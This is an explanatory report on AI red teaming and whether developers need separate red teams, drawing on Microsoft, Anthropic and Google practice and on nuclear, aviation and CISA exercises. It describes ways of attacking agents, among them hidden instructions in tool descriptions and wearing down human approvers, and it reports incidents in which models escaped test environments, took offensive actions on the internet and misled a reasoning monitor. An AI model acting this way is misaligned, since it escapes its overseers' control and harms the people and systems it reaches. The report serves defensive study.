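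Anthropic initially described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but later withdrew that judgement. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the model was on the real internet. The model still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed, but sealing them would have prevented the harm without correcting the model. If Anthropic had kept its first judgement, it might have left the whole problem to the people who configure test environments, and alignment researchers would have had less reason to investigate.

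The Mythos 5 case also shows that a model's reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors of this type would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the same behaviour. At OpenAI, the alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from a conventional security tool that detected what the agents did on the network and with internal accounts. A rule that makes people pause a run works only if something alerts them to the problem, so safety staff who study a model's reasoning and security staff who watch its actions should both be able to trigger a pause.

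## What does a dedicated red team do?

AI developers use the term "red teaming" for three jobs. Some red teamers test whether a new model has dangerous abilities, such as writing working exploits. Others attack a finished product as a criminal would, or use it as a confused or distressed customer might. A few test the company itself by trying to break into its computers or looking for flaws in its argument that a model is safe.

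The term "red team" comes from Cold War exercises in which an American team played the Soviets, according to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*. Security specialists borrowed it a few decades ago, and it has a looser meaning in AI than in their field. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as a third-party evaluation, which would exclude every in-house team described here. In IEEE Spectrum, Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams, advised AI red teamers to be clear about their scope and intent. A company that announces it has "red-teamed" a model may have done only one of the three jobs.

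### Probing a model for dangerous abilities

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team mostly does the first job. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, published in July 2023, describes the company's early work on biological risks and warns that such projects take a great deal of time and expertise. They need specialists because an ordinary tester can't tell whether a model's answer to a question about a pathogen would work.

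By March 2025 the team had tested four model releases. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported that the models were near undergraduate level in cybersecurity and at expert level in some areas of biological knowledge, but did not yet substantially raise national security risks. Models have since become far more capable, and the team has had to update its methods.

One method is to give models a task that real attackers have already completed. In late 2025, Anthropic tested AI agents on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that thieves had exploited. A model might have read about an old theft during training, so the researchers looked separately at contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. In those contracts, two Claude models and GPT-5 found vulnerabilities worth a combined $4.6 million. The team also entered Claude in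 hacking competitions designed for people, where it often finished in the top quarter but trailed the best human teams on the hardest problems. In June 2026, the team published a study of how much models speed up attacks on publicly known flaws that some device owners have not yet patched.

These projects produce measurements. If the team finds that a model can write exploits, engineers cannot simply remove that ability, because it also helps defenders, so the company has to decide who gets access and with what safeguards. Once the test works, it can become an ordinary evaluation.

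The team also builds defences. Anthropic says the team used Claude to prove security properties of more than 100 open-source software libraries and launched a scanner that looks for vulnerabilities in such software. Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* mentions simulated networks in which AI attackers compete against AI defenders. Much of this is closer to a research laboratory's work than to a conventional red team's, and a developer with such a group would still need people to attack its own products and systems.

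### Attacking products at Microsoft

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded Microsoft's AI Red Team in 2018 with cybersecurity specialists, who looked for ordinary security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning models. In a column for SC Media, *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, he recalls that the team's tools and procedures stopped working when it got early access to GPT-4 in 2022. The team had to reconsider who might attack an AI system and what harm they could do.

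Another group at Microsoft, led by Forough Poursabzi, was already studying whether generative AI could harm people even when nobody attacked it. The two groups began working together and recruited a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others. Siva Kumar also mentions experts in bioweapons and social psychology, and says the team's members speak 17 languages. A security engineer can tell whether an attack has reached a private file, but may not know whether a chatbot's reply would make things worse for a suicidal person.

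The team tests some models in isolation, which shows early what the models can do and how people might misuse them. It also tests whole applications, where the model is one component. Microsoft reported in 2023 that dozens of specialists had spent hundreds of hours probing its new Bing chat before release, in addition to earlier red teaming of the underlying GPT-4 model.

#### The threat model

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's team analyses an attack. The team records the system under test, the actor it is imitating, the methods used, the weakness that made the attack possible and the impact. The table shows this analysis for two of the paper's cases.

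| | Automated scams | Bias in an image generator |
|---|---|---|
| System | A leading language model, connected to speech software | A text-to-image model |
| Actor | A scammer | An ordinary user |
| Method | Get the model to adopt the scammer's goal, then let it talk to people | Ask for pictures of "a secretary" or "a boss" without stating a gender, 50 times for each prompt |
| Weakness | Too little safety training | Bias in the model |
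| Impact | A victim loses money or personal information | The images reinforce stereotypes |

Conventional security red teams usually imitate an attacker, but the user of the image generator has done nothing wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a harmful result is probably worse when the user wasn't looking for one. The team generally starts from a possible impact and works backwards to how it could happen, which helps it avoid clever attacks with no serious consequences.

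#### The eight lessons

By October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Applications and features made up 45% of these products, models 24%, plugins 16% and AI assistants that Microsoft calls copilots 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. About three-quarters were therefore software built around a model. The paper draws eight lessons from this work:

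1. Testers should start with what a system can do and where people will use it. A small model that cannot read an encoded message will not follow instructions hidden in one.
2. Simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. One model usually refused dangerous requests typed as text but often complied when they appeared in an image.
3. Red teaming differs from benchmarking, because it can reveal new kinds of harm.
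4. Automation allows a team to test many more possibilities.
5. People are still essential, especially for specialised subjects, unfamiliar cultures and emotionally difficult conversations.
6. Harmful content is common but hard to measure. One bad answer does not show how often it will recur or why the model gave it, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful.
7. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones, such as hidden instructions in documents.
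8. The work is never complete. The team tested and repaired Microsoft's Phi-3 models over several rounds, because each repair could introduce new problems.

These lessons are a good guide to the work but weaker evidence of how well it protects customers. The team chose its own cases, and the paper does not report how many serious flaws the team found, how many the product teams fixed, or how many were discovered only after release.

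#### A case from start to finish

In one operation, the team scanned the software behind an AI service that processed videos and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. The old version had a known type of flaw, server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a company's server send requests for him, including to internal systems he cannot reach himself.

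The red teamers uploaded a specially made video file and checked the service's replies for details of internal resources. An intruder could have used this route to gain greater privileges inside the system. The service's team then installed a secure version of FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The update removed the known flaw, and the isolation should limit the damage from similar flaws not yet found.

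The attack did not depend on the AI model, so testers who only typed prompts into the service would have missed it. Of the paper's five cases, only this one describes the repair, and Bullwinkel and colleagues do not mention a retest.

#### What has changed since 2025

The team has since moved much of its attention to agents. In April 2025 it published a list of ways agents might fail, based largely on interviews and early experience. After a year of attacking agents in actual use, it added seven more failure modes in Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026).

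Several of the additions involve an agent trusting the wrong source. It may read harmful instructions in the description of an outside tool, believe another agent's false claim to have special permissions, or act on text that a person would not notice in an image. Similarly, in tools that connect agents to other software, a malicious server can override instructions from a trusted one. An attacker can also redirect an agent's goal while it appears to be doing its task, or introduce misleading information early in a long session that distorts later decisions. Finally, an agent may reveal which tools it has and when it asks for permission, sometimes simply because someone asks. This helps an attacker plan, whereas a similar leak from a chat product is mostly embarrassing.

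The red teamers bypassed human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. They tired people out with repeated requests, or divided a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to need review. Some attacks needed no human action after someone had started the agent. Microsoft describes the frequency as "very high" but gives no success rate, so the finding is hard to compare with other companies' experience. It is still a good reason to test approval screens as carefully as login pages, because a safeguard that depends on a person clicking "approve" may be much weaker in practice than it looks in a design document.

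### Attacking the company's systems and arguments

Google's AI Red Team does both product and infrastructure work. In 2023 Google listed six kinds of attack that the team practised. Some target a finished model, for example by manipulating it with prompts or extracting its training data. Others, such as corrupting the training data, planting a hidden trigger in the model or stealing the model, may require access to the company's own systems. The team imitates governments, criminals and malicious insiders. Google has said much less about particular operations than Microsoft has, so it is hard to judge how the team's work has changed.

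Since 2026, an infrastructure red team also has to imitate the company's own agents. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) pointed out that misalignment makes the software the adversary, and compared this to a disloyal employee. An agent may already have a valid account and permission to run code, so a test that starts outside the company's network would miss much of the danger. At the time, Sinha and colleagues thought misaligned systems posed very little risk in practice, but the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have since made that judgement out of date.

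#### Alignment Stress-Testing

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for flaws in arguments. Its leader explains in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that a revision of the company's scaling policy required internal review. The best-documented example of the team's work is its written review of a 2025 report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

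*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) mainly concerned Claude Opus 4. It examined nine ways a model could start to cause a catastrophe, including tampering with safety research, copying its own weights and interfering with government decisions. Four people wrote the main report, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review, and METR wrote a separate external review.

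If the report claims that Anthropic would catch a model trying to copy its weights, a reviewer can ask which system would detect the attempt, whether it covers every copy of the model, who would receive the alert and how quickly that person would act. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, says that most of the last several months went on such questions, which took conversations with hundreds of people to answer. One discovery was that a file permissions problem nobody had been tracking was important to two or three of the nine routes.

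The stress-testing team had access to the same information as the authors. It checked their facts, analysed many of the results itself and wrote a critique. The report went through several rounds of revision with both sets of reviewers, and Anthropic changed some of its training to make models' reasoning easier to monitor. The internal reviewers doubted parts of the argument but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low, though not negligible. The authors did not accept every criticism, and Anthropic published the reviews with the disagreements unresolved.

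This was a serious examination of a low-stakes subject. Anthropic (2025) had already decided that Opus 4 was below the level at which its policy would require such a report, and the model had been on sale since May. A negative review in October would have been embarrassing, but it could not have stopped the launch. The internal reviewers also missed a misunderstanding among staff about whether training might have made the model's written reasoning less honest. This became clear only when METR asked about it, according to *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Internal reviewers can look up almost anything, but they may not think to question assumptions that their colleagues share.

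Anthropic has continued the practice. METR (2026) received a draft of the stress-testing team's review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Later reports contain material that is harder to review. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August edition includes a case of unrestricted agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Anyone testing a claim that the company monitors its agents would need to look for exceptions like this one.

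### The steps of an operation

Suppose a developer has built an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and pays each one after an employee approves the payment. A red team has three weeks to test the agent before release.

The product team and the red team first agree on the rules of engagement, which set out what the attackers may do. In the division of responsibilities that Sinha and colleagues describe, the product team defines the scope, the threats it cares about and the results it wants, while the red team contributes its experience and promises to stay within the limits. Here, the rules might allow attacks on a copy of the payment system with fictitious suppliers, but forbid contact with real suppliers. They should also name someone who can stop the operation at any time. If the red team uses AI agents as attackers, someone must also check that the agents cannot reach anything outside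 the scope, because Anthropic's 2026 incidents showed that written limits are not enough.

Next, the team selects its targets. The worst outcome is probably a large payment to a criminal, so the team lists the ways this could happen. An attacker might mislead the agent with a false invoice, mislead the employee who approves it, or change a supplier's bank details in the database. The team's choice of tools can affect which of these it tests. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* compares this to choosing tools for testing a bank, where lockpicks help a tester get through a door but may make it harder to talk their way past the staff. A team that brings only software for writing prompts will probably test the agent and neglect the database.

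The team usually starts its attack with simple methods and repeats them, because a model's failures are often intermittent. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If an attack works 2% of the time, 50 attempts would reveal the problem about 64% of the time, and 150 attempts about 95%. A tester who tries each attack only once will miss many weaknesses that a patient criminal would find.

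The red team records each finding so that somebody else can reproduce it. The record should include the model version, its settings, the input, the number of attempts and successes, and the damage an attacker could do. For the invoice agent, the team might write "paid a false supplier in 6 of 50 attempts, each after an employee approved it". The team should also explain how serious the problem is without exaggerating, because product engineers will soon stop listening to a team that calls everything critical.

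Once the red team hands over its findings, the product team is responsible for fixing the problem. The engineers working on the invoice agent, for example, might discover that employees approved false payments because they saw only the agent's own summary. They could change the screen to show the payee and amount taken directly from the payment instruction. In 2024, Microsoft's AI Red Team had an extra step, sending its findings to a separate measurement team that assessed how serious the threat was before other specialists dealt with it.

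Finally, the red team repeats the original attack and tries variations. If the new screen stops the false invoices but employees still approve a large payment split into ten small ones, the finding should stay open. Zenko warned that when a system keeps changing, testers are "just chasing the past". The developer can reduce this problem by freezing one version during the operation and then adding the successful attacks to the automatic tests that every later version must pass.

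### What automation changes

Microsoft's team used to probe systems entirely by hand but now relies heavily on PyRIT, its free software for automated attacks. PyRIT can produce variations of a prompt, send them to the system being tested and use another model to score the answers.

For example, a red teamer might write 20 prompts. If the software makes 50 versions of each and tries every version ten times, it will collect 10,000 answers. If a scoring model flags 2% of them, a person then has 200 to read, and should also read a sample of the other 9,800 in case the model missed any harmful ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models could recognise obvious problems such as hate speech fairly well, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons.

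Anthropic divided the work similarly when it searched for tests that had reached the internet. Anthropic says a simple scan for signs such as public web addresses cut 481 million records to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. People could not have read even the reduced set, but they still had to decide what the scan should look for and which records to include.

Automation also makes red teaming available to companies without specialists. Microsoft (2025) built PyRIT into a service that customers can use to test their own models and agents. In 2026 it launched Project Perception, in which "red" agents look for weaknesses, "blue" agents judge which ones matter and "green" agents fix them. Google released a comparable system in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*. These systems can work through a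 network far faster than people can. But if all the agents run on the same model, they may share its blind spots and all miss the same attack.

ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) notes that an agent under test may help the red team devise a strategy against the agent's own environment. This could save the testers days of exploration, but they would have to check the agent's answers, since it may be wrong about its own tools.

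Red teamers are therefore likely to spend less time typing prompts and more time choosing targets, checking the scoring and judging difficult cases. Judging those cases can be unpleasant, because the answers a machine cannot classify may be the most disturbing. Microsoft says it has procedures that let staff step away from such material and offers them mental health support.

### What AI and cyber red teams can learn from each other

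Sinha and colleagues, several of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, argue that AI red teaming should develop as a branch of cyber red teaming. Attackers will exploit weaknesses in either the model or the surrounding software, so a team that tests only one will miss weaknesses in the other.

They draw on an earlier review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported agreeing rules beforehand, scanning the system or exploiting ordinary software. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. These findings concern published research, which may differ from what companies do. Microsoft's team was already combining the two kinds of red teaming, as the FFmpeg case shows.

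AI red teams could adopt several habits from security. One is to specify a realistic attacker, since researchers have sometimes celebrated getting a model to reveal information that anyone could find with a web search. Security teams also have established ways to warn others about a flaw. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting a model's training data. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness, which better coordination might have prevented. Security testers also share large, well-supported collections of tools, whereas AI red teams tend to use research code that nobody maintains.

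Cyber red teams have to get used to flaws that nobody knows how to repair. For more than a decade, researchers have studied images that fool AI classifiers, with little progress. Security has a few comparable problems, such as Spectre, a family of processor flaws that companies manage by blocking known attacks and adding layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording each general weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate instance. A team that blocks one hidden instruction could then close that instance without claiming to have fixed the general weakness.

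Some researchers would rather build separate institutions for AI flaws, including disclosure centres and bug bounties. They worry that cybersecurity procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that even if AI systems are different in kind from other software, their vulnerabilities are not. Their argument is convincing for attacks on agents, which often combine a manipulated model with an ordinary software flaw. It is less convincing for a chatbot that gives bad advice to a grieving user, because there is no attacker to imitate and knowledge of networks helps little.

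A developer can get most of the benefits of merging its teams without doing so permanently. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that groups with several kinds of expertise examine the whole system as well as the model. For the invoice agent, the group might include a network specialist, someone who knows how models fail and someone who understands how tired employees approve payments. For the grieving user, a psychologist would be more useful than the network specialist.

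## Does a developer need a separate red team?

A developer can attack its own systems without a separate red team. For example, it could ask the engineers who built an invoice agent to spend three weeks trying to defraud it. A separate team has full-time members and a manager outside the groups that build models and products. The case for having one depends on three premises: builders share assumptions, so they overlook the same flaws; their managers reward them for shipping, so they have a reason not to look too hard; and attacking well takes full-time practice.

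### Blind spots, and a way to count them

Engineers who design a system together tend to agree about what cannot happen. If they all believe that agents in separate test environments cannot communicate, nobody writes a test for communication between them. Someone who has never heard the reasons for the design might try to get the agents to communicate.

The US missile defence programme deliberately used this kind of ignorance. It asked small groups of young officers and civil servants, all recent engineering graduates, to defeat American missile defences without giving them any classified information about those defences. The groups often built working countermeasures with commercial software and standard machine tools, and the programme demonstrated several in flight tests. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, described the exercise in its review *The Role and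 Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), but could not tell whether it had much effect on the missile defences themselves.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by a method called capture-recapture, which can also give a rough idea of what a second team adds. Suppose the builders find 40 flaws in an agent. A red team that hasn't seen their list finds 30, including 20 that the builders also found. The red team therefore caught half of the builders' 40 flaws. If it caught half of all the flaws, its 30 findings imply a total of about 60:

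N = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

| | Red team found | Red team missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders found | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Builders missed | 10 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Total | 30 | about 30 | about 60 |

Together the teams found 50 different flaws, so about 10 remain. The builders alone would have left about 20.

This estimate assumes that a flaw one team misses is no harder than average for the other team to find. That assumption fails when the teams share blind spots. Suppose the agent has 100 flaws, and 40 of them depend on something both teams take for granted. Neither team finds those 40, and the other 60 produce the same counts as before. The formula still gives a total of 60 with 10 left to find, when 50 remain.

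More generally, let *p* be the builders' chance of finding a particular flaw and *q* the red team's chance. The expected overlap is N times the average of *pq* across all the flaws. When the same flaws are hard for both teams, the average of *pq* is larger than the product of the separate averages of *p* and *q*. The overlap is then larger than the formula assumes, and the estimate is too low because the formula divides by the overlap. In the example, *p* averages 0.4 and *q* averages 0.3, which multiply to 0.12, but *pq* averages 0.2, so the estimate is 100 × 0.12 ÷ 0.2 = 60.

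Teams that search in different places cause the opposite error. If the builders test only the model's answers and the red team tests only the network, they may have no findings in common, and in that case the formula gives no usable number. A developer should therefore compare counts only for parts of the system that both teams searched.

A formally separate red team could still share most of the builders' blind spots if its members came from the same laboratories as the builders and used the same model to generate attacks. Blind spots are therefore a better reason to recruit people with different backgrounds than to give the red team a different manager.

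### Testers with a stake in the result

A separate red team does little to prevent cheating if the people it tests can learn its plans. Nuclear sites regularly test their guards with mock attacks, which provide good evidence on incentives. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) examines a June 2003 test at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. The guards had seen computer models of the attacks the day before, which made the result "tainted and unreliable", according to *Guards Cheated Nuke Security Drills* (2004). Guards had received attack plans in advance since the mid-1980s, sometimes including the exact building and wall. Managers had also replaced less prepared guards with their best ones.

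At commercial nuclear plants, the problem was a conflict of interest. In 2004 the industry's trade body hired Wackenhut, a security company, to supply the mock attackers for exercises that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) evaluated. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, so a successful mock attack could embarrass the attackers' own employer.

According to a letter from the NRC, the industry promised that the attackers' manager would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, that the attackers would come from all sites, including those guarded by competitors, and that nobody would attack their home plant. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) found these steps reasonable. But they were voluntary, the NRC had no power to enforce them, and nobody could guarantee that the two sides of the company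 did not share information. The inspectors also learned that an employee of a plant operator, while on loan to the trade body, may have passed on the date of an exercise at one of the operator's plants.

Even so, the inspectors watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign that anyone had compromised the exercises. The NRC chose the targets, approved the attack plans, had observers follow the attackers and decided the result. Three visits can't rule out a leak elsewhere, but they are some evidence that a conflict of interest is manageable when someone without a stake picks the targets and decides the result. An AI developer whose red teamers belong to the group they attack, as Anthropic's Safeguards engineers do, could use the same arrangement.

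### How much practice attackers need

Before September 2001, the mock attackers at American nuclear plants were police officers or guards from the same or other plants. In later pilot exercises, such teams did not always fight as well as a credible enemy would. The NRC's staff considered creating a permanent force, but would have had to hire 40 full-time employees. They instead recommended training a pool of attackers from the industry, partly because its members could return to their own plants after two or three years and teach the guards what they had learned.

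The NRC Office of the Inspector General records that the industry disliked the idea of a single team because it feared that the attackers would eventually become better than the enemy the plants had to be able to stop. The industry evidently believed that practice would improve the attackers. Its complaint was partly fair, since a plant that loses to an unrealistically strong attacker learns little about whether it meets the required standard. The complaint carries less weight for an AI developer, whose likely attackers include foreign intelligence services and its own increasingly capable AI agents.

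People can work on a red team full time without making a career of it. The Defense Science Board expected most members to be temporary, and noted that members often called their time on the team the best training they had ever had. It also warned that many talented people lack the temperament for the work. A developer could keep a small permanent core to maintain the tools and methods, and bring in researchers and engineers for a year or two at a time. The newcomers would know the latest models, though they shouldn't attack anything they had recently built.

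### A separate team whose findings went unheeded

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a red team that met all three premises, but it still achieved little. The FAA set it up after the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 to test airport security by imitating terrorists. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the team's leaders, told the commission investigating the attacks of September 2001 that the team got through security up to 90% of the time (Dzakovic, 2003, *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*). He said that in 1996 it put 31 simulated bombs into checked baggage at a European airport, and all 31 reached American aircraft.

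Ordinary FAA inspectors also tested airports, but where a field office reported that screeners detected 90% of its test objects, the red team found a detection rate of about 10%. A list of the field offices' passed tests would have been badly misleading without the red team's figures.

According to Dzakovic, managers responded by telling the team not to write up some findings and not to retest some of the worst airports. In August 1999 his manager ordered the team to warn the local FAA office a couple of days before each test of the explosives-detection machines. The next two airports detected everything. He then stopped giving notice, and the results fell back to their usual level. Two airports are a small sample, but the change was large and the advance notice is the obvious explanation.

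This account comes from one man who was in a long dispute with his employer. He acknowledges that the inspector general reported no evidence for his specific charges, but says the investigation ignored documents and witnesses. A government report did accept his broader complaint that the team "was grossly mismanaged" and that this had endangered the public. None of this shows that better screening would have stopped the hijackers.

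The red team's manager was only two levels below the FAA's administrator, reporting through the head of aviation security, but nobody at the top had to fix what the team found or explain in writing why they hadn't. A developer could repeat this mistake even if it moved its red team directly under the chief executive.

The US military's experience was similar. The Defense Science Board called the record of its red teams "mixed at best". Some teams tried to work out what their sponsor wanted to hear, while others were so far removed from decisions that decision-makers could ignore them. In a large war game in 2002, the enemy side's commander complained about limits on his freedom to act, and the board concluded that the exercise was more a demonstration than an experiment.

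The board's best example of a lasting programme was a Navy team that since the early 1970s had looked for ways to find and threaten America's own missile submarines. It had steady funding, highly competent people, detailed access to the submarine programme and freedom to criticise it. It answered to a senior official who was outside that programme's management but could order corrections. The board thought an organisation's culture mattered more than creating a red team or putting someone in charge of it.

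### What CISA's attacks revealed

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, runs a red team that attacks other organisations with their agreement. Its reports are useful because they describe what the defenders did as well as how the attackers got in. CISA (2023) describes an organisation with mature security that noticed nothing throughout the assessment, even when the red team tried to set off a response. A login check that required a second proof of identity kept the team out of one sensitive system. The organisation's preventive controls were evidently better than its ability to notice an intruder, and a review of its policies might not have revealed this difference.

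In August 2026 CISA published the results of two exercises that it had run at the same time with similar methods. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) compares them. At a government services organisation, CISA's red team took over the central system for managing accounts, then checked the security staff's email and found that nobody had noticed. The staff had thousands of false alarms to deal with. They examined some alerts that the attack had caused, but could not work out who owned the affected system and marked the alerts as false.

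The other organisation was a water utility, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). Its staff quickly spotted the first attempts and isolated the affected machines, so the exercise continued on the assumption that an attacker had already got in. Their response delayed the red team, which still gained full control from that starting point because someone had left a password in a readable file.

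These reports are strong evidence that a skilled outside team finds serious weaknesses, including in how people respond to alarms. They are much weaker evidence that organisations with red teams suffer fewer real attacks, because CISA does not follow comparable organisations without them.

### The rules for European finance

The EU has gone further than most regulators by requiring important financial firms to undergo realistic attacks. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, testers use intelligence about a firm's likely attackers to imitate their methods on the firm's live systems. Jones Day's *EU Standards for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2025) explains that a supplementary regulation sets common standards for planning and running the tests, fixing the weaknesses they reveal and reporting to supervisors.

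Articles 26 and 27 of the Act let many firms use their own staff as testers if the supervisor approves and checks that the firm has enough dedicated staff and has avoided conflicts of interest. Intelligence about likely attackers must still come from outside the firm, and the firm must hire external testers for at least every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use external testers. The supplementary regulation adds standards for internal testers' independence and competence, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Delegated Regulation on threat-led penetration testing published in OJ* (2025).

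European legislators therefore accepted internal red teams as useful but did not trust them alone, especially at the firms whose failure would do the most damage. That was a considered judgement, and it doesn't show that the rules work. Austria's financial supervisor expects firms classed as critical to undergo such a test every three years, according to FMA's *DORA*, so few can yet have completed a second one under the Act. Three years between tests would also be far too long for an AI developer, which may release several generations of models in that time. The supervisor's wider testing rules also require firms to prove they have fixed the problems found, and that requirement would be easier to copy.

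### Objections

Some researchers suspect that AI red teaming is mostly for show. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) examined recent industry cases and surveyed the research literature. They found that it was unclear what the term means and what role red teaming could play in regulation. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes red teaming as a small part of the tools a developer needs. Even Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, say it is healthy to have a good deal of scepticism about its efficacy.

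This criticism applies mainly to what companies claim in public, and a developer could answer part of it by stating what its red team attacked and what it left out. Inside the company, managers can ask whether the team's work has affected any decisions. The US Air Force's red team counted itself successful when its data changed a development plan or a purchase. A team that has never delayed a launch or forced a redesign is more likely to exist for show than to be working on very safe products.

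A separate team may also lose touch with the people who build the models. It may attack an outdated version of the system, misunderstand the design or deliver its criticism after the developer has spent the money. The Defense Science Board saw this happen and recommended close contact between red teams and the programmes they challenge, but warned that too much contact could make a team less independent. To balance the two, the red team can keep its plan secret during an attack and go through everything with the builders afterwards.

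Test findings are useful only if someone acts on them. During a 2023 exercise at a US federal agency, CISA's team promptly reported the unpatched device that had let it in, but the agency took more than two weeks to install an available patch, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. The team spent five months on the network undetected. A developer with a long list of serious known flaws should probably hire people to fix them before it hires more people to find them. That is a reason to delay a red team, but slow fixes would make the builders' own tests just as useless.

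Skilled attackers are also scarce. At the illustrative company with 2,000 engineers and 27 security specialists, a red team of five would take up almost a fifth of the specialists and would still lack experts in biology or psychology. The largest developers can staff such a team. A smaller developer would do better to hire an outside team for a few weeks before each major release and keep its own specialists on design and repairs.

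Purple teaming, which doesn't separate attackers from defenders, is a quick way to improve alarms. But defenders who know about an attack can't demonstrate that they would have noticed it, as the airports' perfect scores suggest. In its longest exercises, CISA first runs a red-team attack without notice, then works directly with the defenders on the weaknesses it found.

Outside testers have no career inside the company to protect, although they may want another contract. They bring different assumptions, which should reduce shared blind spots, but they have less time and know less about the models. They can also introduce weaknesses. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an exercise in which the attackers got in through something an earlier outside tester had left behind. Anthropic's models reached the internet through an outside tester's environment. A large developer probably needs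 its own team for frequent attacks that depend on inside knowledge, and outsiders to test the assumptions that team no longer questions.

### Would a red team have prevented the failures of 2026?

A team that attacked only OpenAI's products would almost certainly have missed the route to Hugging Face, because that route ran through research infrastructure. Sabin reports that the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the software-package store they had also used as their message board.

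Suppose a red team had started inside one of the test environments, with the same access as an agent and the goal of getting out. It would probably have soon noticed that agents in different environments could all write to the same server. It might not have found the unknown flaw, which OpenAI's earlier testing of the environment had also missed. But it could have asked for control of the server, on the assumption that someone would eventually break into it, and then tried to reach the internet from there. This would have shown how much depended on a single piece of software, and OpenAI could then have closed the route without knowing about the flaw.

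A red team could also have tested the on-call responders by imitating, without warning them, an agent that scanned the network during a cyber evaluation. If they had traced the activity to the evaluation and let it continue, as they did with real agents on 27 June, OpenAI would have learned in a harmless exercise that its rule for stopping a run was unclear. Staff at the government services organisation in CISA's 2026 exercise made a similar mistake when they dismissed real alerts from a system they didn't understand.

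Responders at an AI developer already have trouble telling an authorised hacking test from an unauthorised attack, and red team exercises make this harder by adding more alarms that look real. They need a contact who can quickly confirm whether an attack is an exercise, and a rule to treat it as real until that person answers.

OpenAI could have acted in time without any of this, because its staff had already seen agents communicate, scan the network and crash a server. But the organisation was not passing warnings on, and a red team's report might not have been passed on either if it had gone to the same responders. The red team would have helped most if it had sent its findings to a senior executive who had to reply, because she would then have heard about the weakness in the server before the agents used it.

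At Anthropic, a red team with permission to test contractors might have found the open internet connection, but an ordinary check before each evaluation would also have found it and cost much less. Neither company's red team could have removed the models' tendency to go beyond their instructions, but either could have given alignment researchers an earlier example of it to study.

### The conditions for an effective red team

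A large frontier developer has good reason to have a separate red team, because its model weights attract serious attackers and its agents resemble them. But the case for one depends on conditions that formally separating the team doesn't guarantee.

Red teamers need access to designs, source code, logs and incident records, and to accounts with the same permissions as the company's agents. For some exercises they should work without the inside information, as the young officers did with missile defences. In either case the company must give them access to research systems as well as products.

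The red team must also be free to choose its targets. A manager may have a good reason to forbid an attack, such as the risk of damaging a training run, but should record the reason and offer a safe copy of the system instead. The team should be able to attack contractors' environments with the contractors' agreement, and to test whether a risk that someone has formally accepted is as small as they claimed. Managers who need to know about an exercise shouldn't be able to warn the people it tests.

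The red team should send serious findings to an executive who is outside the group being tested and has the authority and budget to order repairs. The Navy's team had such an official, but the senior managers above the FAA's team could ignore its findings. The executive should therefore also have to answer each serious finding in writing by a fixed date. If she declines to act, the board should receive the finding and her answer.

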